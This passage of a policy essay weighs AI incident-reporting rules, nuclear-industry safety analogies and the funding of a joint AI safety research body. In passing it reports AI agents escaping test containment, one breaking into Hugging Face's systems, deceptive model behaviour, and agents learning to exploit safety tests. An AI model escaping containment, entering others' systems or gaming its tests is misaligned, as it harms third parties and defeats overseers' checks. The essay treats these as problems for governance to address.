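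Staff at AI companies have less protection than pilots when they report problems. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn in good faith of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law. An engineer who noticed odd network traffic might have struggled to show either. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, although outsiders do some of the testing.

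Removing names from incident reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot can stay anonymous among thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that a rival might recognise one from the details of a report. The law would therefore have to protect developers that report incidents.

### Reports as evidence in court

NASA can offer pilots leniency because the FAA has agreed to it. SAFE has no such agreement. The newsletter TinyFish points out that SAFE's draft says "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the logs that a member had preserved to help other companies.

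Legal liability discourages the early warnings that would be most useful. If OpenAI had written a report about the irregular activity in May, Hugging Face could later have used it to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger and continued testing anyway. OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to advise against writing the report.

One remedy is a safe harbour, a law that protects companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, and GovAI recommends a pilot scheme. But politicians may not want to help. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the break-in, and a reader who replied to Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers or voters would give AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes.

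A law offering narrower protection might be easier to pass. It could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a company's incident report but let them use evidence they obtained elsewhere, including the company's original logs. The FAA treats pilots' reports to NASA in much the same way. Victims would lose little, because the company would remain liable for the harm it caused. Its staff could also write down what they thought had gone wrong without creating evidence against it.

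Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback" to SAFE and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged warnings about attackers. But a company whose own agent attacks someone else is in a very different legal position from a victim. The two developers with the best-known escapes had not joined the alliance.

### What the law already requires

Voluntary schemes now exist alongside legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. The attorney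 general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

Amendments made the law weaker than its sponsors first wanted. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries, which are confidential, might have alerted officials to the risk of an escape, but they do not replace a report of an actual escape.

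OpenAI told the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. However, GovAI found that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. A European regulator could therefore know about a fault that other developers were about to repeat.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that New York and Illinois have passed versions with stronger requirements. In Congress, two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI then announced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*.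 Companies can disclose more than the law requires, but each still decides when to do so.

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about near misses. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include them, along with independent investigations of the serious ones. The Forum fears that broad rules would give regulators more reports than they could handle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent investigation agency.

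A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems best. The law could require a report whenever a model escapes containment or enters another organisation's systems, even during a test, and leave smaller warnings to the Forum or SAFE. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without making companies report every time an agent tried to access something and was blocked.

### What gave nuclear inspections their force

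Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider voluntary consortia to have been key to improving safety. They argue that such bodies can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't seem to expect industry to manage these risks alone.

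American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It sends experienced plant operators to inspect members' plants. According to a document from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the companies gave INPO enough authority to press any of them to change because they recognised that one company's actions affected them all.

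Shared insurance gave nuclear plant owners a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners may have to pay additional premiums after a serious accident at someone else's plant. Suppose 50 owners run equal risks and split the additional cost of any accident equally. Each owner can then expect 98% of what it pays to come from accidents at other owners' plants. Each also bears only 2% of the additional cost of its own accident, so the other 49 have good reason to insist on inspections.

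Devanney, a commentator who rates INPO far above the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is therefore voluntary mainly in name. The NRC can also enforce federal safety rules, so a company that ignored its peers would still have to answer to the government.

INPO seems to have helped. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites 1998 MIT modelling that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer plants also saved their owners money. But the NRC also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

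AI developers have no shared insurance of this kind. Congress could require it, and insurers could then demand inspections and incident reports as a condition of coverage. If six equal developers shared the cost of any large accident, five sixths of each developer's expected bill would come from its rivals' accidents, so each would be much less willing to let the others keep their near misses secret.

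*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the nuclear scheme, Price-Anderson, caps companies' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so they would not have to pay for the worst accidents in full. A similar cap would be a large favour to AI developers. Congress would be foolish to grant it without also requiring independent inspections and giving a regulator the power to act on their findings.

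## Who would fund and join a joint AI safety research body?

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has called for a "SEMATECH for AI". In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, he proposes a consortium with a narrow purpose and "real private capital". It would pay for research that the market undersupplies, share the results widely and close once it had done its job.

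Frazier wants the consortium to study new kinds of AI, develop tests of what models can do, and help the United States keep up with foreign rivals. Only the tests are clearly safety work. Developers would want to keep new kinds of AI to themselves, much as SEMATECH's members refused to share their manufacturing recipes, so a body limited to safety would have a better chance of attracting them.

The proposal also overstates Intel's return from SEMATECH. Frazier writes that Intel paid $17 million in total and saved $300 million. But Irwin and Klenow report that Intel paid about $17 million a year and estimated its own savings at $200 million to $300 million. Over five years Intel would have paid about $85 million, so it saved between two and four dollars for each dollar it paid, instead of nearly 18.

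The end date would need to be in the contract. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit understanding in 1987 that federal money would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. The money did stop, but the consortium carried on for almost two more decades.

Alternatively, the government could run an institute, as the Department of Commerce now plans to do with the national chip centre. It could study problems that companies would prefer to ignore and publish everything that was safe to release. But it would depend on one funder, and developers might refuse to show it their unreleased models. Its plans could also become outdated. CSIS reports that European chip programmes of SEMATECH's time often had fixed research agendas, run by officials with little industry experience.

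Felstead suggests a third design, in which developers contract directly with one another to share computing power for safety work. He thinks this would allow deeper cooperation than working through an intermediary like the Frontier Model Forum. Shared computing would also help smaller developers and make it harder for a company to neglect safety work when its own chips were busy.

| Design | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who sees the results |
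|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's consortium | Mostly companies | Mostly companies | Everyone, for most results |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | Government | Everyone, except for dangerous material |
| Shared computing power | The developers taking part | The same developers | Whoever the contract allows |

### What would 1% of sales raise?

SEMATECH's members paid 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million a year. None of the leading AI developers has published sales for all of 2026, so the calculation below multiplies third-quarter figures by four. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion. Google's cloud business took in $30.71 billion, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), and Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion in revenue for the whole company. SpaceX,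 which owns Elon Musk's AI business, took in $7.6 billion from AI, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish full accounts. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

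| Developer | Sales counted | Yearly rate | 1% of sales | With a $15 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole company | $50 billion | $500 million | $15 million |
| Anthropic | Whole company | $68 billion | $680 million | $15 million |
| Google | Cloud business | $123 billion | $1,230 million | $15 million |
| Meta | Whole company | $258 billion | $2,580 million | $15 million |
| SpaceX | AI business | $30 billion | $300 million | $15 million |
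| Total | | $529 billion | $5,290 million | $75 million |

The uncapped figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI sale. If Google paid on all of its parent company's revenue, its dues would rise from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and would certainly object to paying more than Google, but AI helps choose the advertisements, so nobody could say exactly how much of its revenue to count. SpaceX's figure includes computing power leased to others, reportedly including Anthropic and Google, so some of the same money would be charged twice. The figures are also changing quickly. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

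The capped total of $75 million is small for these companies but large compared with their current joint efforts. It is 25 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year and more than six times the whole AI Safety Fund. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in one quarter, a rate of $75 million about every three hours.

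If the body spent all its money renting advanced AI chips at an illustrative $3 an hour each, $75 million would pay for about 2,900 chips running all year. That would be enough to test and modify existing models, but probably far from enough to train a frontier model. The uncapped $5.3 billion would pay for about 200,000 chips. With that many, the body could become a frontier developer itself, and its members would hardly want to fund another rival.

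A worse problem with uncapped dues is that the largest payers would lose money. Suppose each dollar of joint research is worth 30 cents to each member and nothing to outsiders. A company gains by joining only if it pays less than 30% of the budget. Meta would pay 49%, so it would stay out. Google would then be paying 45% of the remaining budget, so it would leave too. Anthropic would follow for the same reason, and then OpenAI. Irwin and Klenow thought large chipmakers might get more out of each dollar of joint research than small ones. That would slow the departures, but a cap is a much simpler solution.

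A cap of $100 million would be a reasonable compromise. All five companies would reach it, so they would each pay $100 million. The $500 million total would be enough to rent about 19,000 chips, or to rent fewer and hire a good research staff.

### Would each developer pay?

If five developers pay equal dues and the government adds nothing, the joining condition becomes

5θ − 4γ > 1.

As in the calculation for SEMATECH, θ is the value of a dollar of joint research to each member, and γ is its value to a developer outside. With θ at 0.3, near the top of the range that fits SEMATECH's results, the left side is 1.5 if outsiders get nothing, and joining is worthwhile. If outsiders get as much as members, the left side is 0.3 and each developer should stay out. Developers break even when γ is 0.125, which is about 42% of the value members get.

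The condition is harder to meet with only five members. Even if outsiders get nothing, θ must exceed 0.2, whereas with SEMATECH's fourteen members and no public match, it would have had to exceed only about 0.07.

Secrecy is a bad rule for safety research, even though the calculation favours it as a way to attract members. If the body finds a way to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, every developer should have it, including those that paid nothing. Members would benefit too, because an accident at another company could harm their customers or lead governments to restrict them. Suppose that 0.1 of θ's 0.3 comes from outsiders becoming safer. Withholding the results then lowers θ to 0.2, and the left side falls from 1.5 to 1, so members no longer gain anything by joining.

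With low dues, though, the temptation to free ride is also small. When results are open, a developer gets back 30 cents of each dollar it pays, so staying out saves it 70 cents. Staying out would save a developer $10.5 million a year under SEMATECH's cap and $70 million under a $100 million cap. Without a cap, OpenAI would save $350 million, a much stronger reason to refuse. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales, the risk of revealing secrets or lending out good researchers probably matters more than $10.5 million.

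### Making membership worthwhile

The five developers could sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. Each would then choose between having no joint body and having one that returns $1.50 for every dollar the developer pays in, so joining would make sense even if the results were open to everyone. But a member could leave later and keep using the others' work. SEMATECH dealt with this by requiring two years' notice, and the Forum already asks members to help fund it for at least three years.

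A public match would also help, but a one-for-one match like SEMATECH's would not be enough, because it would let outsiders get at most 83% of the members' benefit. Completely open results would require the government to add at least $2.33 for every private dollar, or 70% of the budget. With SEMATECH's cap, that comes to $175 million a year. The amount itself is not unreasonable, since the national chip centre's operator was to receive $7.4 billion over ten years.

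Political support for public funding would be harder to win. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other available funds at the end of September, and a source told Fortune that OpenAI had $130 billion. Legislators could fairly ask why such companies need help. The best answer is that the public would be paying for results everyone could use, so Congress should require publication in return for the money.

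The government could also contribute facilities. According to CSIS, SEMATECH and Sandia National Laboratories made a $110 million agreement in 1989 that let American firms use Sandia's equipment and experts. For AI, the government could similarly offer time on a national laboratory's computers. This would mainly attract universities and smaller developers. A few thousand chips would make little difference to a company like Anthropic, which expects to spend $451.6 billion on commitments, nearly all for computing, by the end of 2030.

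Large developers might still prefer to pay their dues in computing power, but they could overstate its value, as with the staff time and old data that drug companies contributed in Europe. The body could avoid this by accepting only the computing power it needed and valuing it at the price it would pay elsewhere.

A say over the research is probably the more useful incentive for large developers. Members of the Structural Genomics Consortium nominate proteins for it to study and let everyone see the results. An AI developer could likewise ask the body to investigate a failure it had seen in its own models. The developer could also receive a private comparison of its models with its rivals', similar to SEMATECH's anonymous comparison of factories. Both benefits would reward members without keeping general safety methods from anyone. But they may not keep members for long, because most of the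 Structural Genomics Consortium's recent paying members have left.

Customers and insurers could push developers to join. Forlini describes particularly strong competition for business customers, so a few large banks or government agencies could apply pressure by buying only from members. With SEMATECH's cap, a developer would lose the gain from staying out if doing so lost it contracts that brought in more than $10.5 million a year in profit. Insurers helped make membership of the nuclear industry's inspection body almost compulsory. To do the same for AI, they would first need a way to judge whether membership made accidents less likely.

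A law could require developers to fund the body. That would end free riding among the companies it covered, and it would be fairer than asking the most careful ones to pay for everyone. But it wouldn't ensure that the body had good researchers.

This is a serious difficulty, because about a third of SEMATECH's early staff were engineers on loan, and CSIS cites an account that most of its leading technical people were among them. AI developers compete fiercely for technical staff. Felstead cites a 2025 report that Meta had hired one person from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million, which is more than a body with $75 million a year would receive in two and a half years. The body could not outbid its members for staff, so it would need them to lend people and promise not to recruit one another's staff during the loan. Lawyers would have to check that promise, since agreements not to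 hire can break competition law.

### Who would stay out?

If members get no public match and keep the results to themselves, they get back more than they pay only if at least four of the five join. Four members would each get back $1.20 for every dollar they paid, but three would each get only 90 cents. The Forum's 2025 annual report did not list SpaceX's AI business as a member, so the body might already need all four of the others. Adding Microsoft and Amazon, which do belong to the Forum, would make it less dependent on any one company joining.

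A consortium that covers only part of an industry also imposes costs on other firms, according to an argument by the economist Linda Cohen that Irwin and Klenow cite. In AI, customers might come to expect every developer to use a safety test that was available only to members. A small developer outside the consortium would then lose business even if its model were just as safe. This is another reason to publish the tests, even if members keep some of the advice to themselves.

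Chinese developers would be much harder to include. SEMATECH could exclude foreign-owned firms without defeating its purpose, which was to help American industry, though critics quoted by CSIS attacked its "fixation" on saving American companies in a global business. A safety body has more to lose by leaving out developers, because a dangerous model can harm people no matter where it was trained. But American companies suspect Chinese competitors of copying their models, and would probably refuse to tell them about security weaknesses.

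The most practical arrangement would let anyone use published test designs and have a smaller group exchange dangerous details. A Chinese developer could run the tests without joining, and a neutral organisation might confirm the results. Sharing the designs would be worthwhile even if the developer never paid, because letting one more company read them costs almost nothing.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, or watch how everyone uses it. Research on monitoring a company's own service is therefore less useful to them than research on safeguards that survive when someone else retrains the model. But the division between open-weight developers and other companies is becoming less clear. Amazon, a Forum member, released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, so members might want both kinds of research.

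SEMATECH's founders also had a common rival in Japan. The American share of the world market for chipmaking equipment fell from 69% in 1983 to 51% in 1988, while Japan's rose from 25% to 40%, according to the Fulcrum article. American AI developers have no comparable decline to unite them. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's growth has stalled, but Forlini names Anthropic and Google among the companies putting pressure on it. OpenAI's most serious rival may therefore be another member of the research body.

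The American developers all face competition from China, but it affects them differently. A company that depends on selling access to its models probably has more to fear from a cheap copy than one that makes most of its money from advertising. The crashes of the 1990s gave airlines a better shared reason to cooperate. AI developers could likewise work together to prevent serious accidents, preferably before one kills hundreds of people.

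### Can a consortium keep up with the models?

SEMATECH was incorporated in August 1987 and built its factory in 32 weeks, but it took roughly three or four years to settle on its most successful work, which was with equipment makers. At that pace, an AI body founded in early 2027 would settle on its main work in 2030 or 2031.

By then its members might have replaced their models many times, and a study of one model's weaknesses could be obsolete before a committee had approved the budget. In the last five months of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Google released Neon and Amazon released Ergo. By October, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model".

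The body could rent chips and pay existing research groups, so it would not need to build much. SEMATECH made a similar choice when it finished only part of its factory in 1989 and gave more money to outside projects. It also dropped a plan to build new clean rooms for every generation of chips, according to CSIS. An AI body could go further and begin with a single test that all its members already wanted, then decide each year whether to continue.

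The joint body would also do best to work on things that last. A good method for comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't can be reused with new questions, even though a set of virology questions may become too easy within a year. Safe test environments and common definitions of an incident should also outlast several models.

Rapid progress makes early access more valuable. SEMATECH's members could get equipment six to nine months ahead of outsiders, whereas an AI developer might pay for even a three-month lead. A joint AI safety body could give its members that lead on tools that make testing cheaper. Delaying a warning about a fault, or a fix for it, would be irresponsible, because three months is long enough for an outsider to release a model with the same fault.

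### What if AI agents do the research?

Automation could remove part of the reason to pool research, because AI agents may eventually do much of the work of finding and testing fixes for safety problems. Anthropic has already let METR study how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

If they do, each company will have less need to share the cost of finding a fix. Suppose five developers would each spend $10 million on the same project. Doing it once, together, would save them $40 million in total. If agents cut the project's cost to $1 million, pooling would save only $4 million, and paying the lawyers and managers needed to arrange it could use up much of that. A developer might reasonably prefer to start immediately with its own agents.

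The gains would probably also be uneven. A company with better agents and more chips can do more research alone, so it has less reason to join, while a smaller developer may gain a lot from its rivals' work. In MELLODDY, the companies that contributed the most data seemed to gain the least.

But agents can search for a fix only once somebody has noticed a failure and decided how to measure it. Developers would have to check that a fix found on a small model works on a much larger one. One company's agents can't learn from another's incidents unless the companies share their records. Experiments on large models also take a lot of computing power, even when the researchers cost almost nothing.

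Automation therefore strengthens the case for pooling tests and incident records, and weakens the case for pooling the search for fixes. If every developer's agents are trying to improve a score on the same test, a mistake in that test could lead all of them to produce models that look safer but are not. A joint body could pay people to look for such mistakes, keep some tests secret from the agents, and replace a test once the agents had learned to exploit it.
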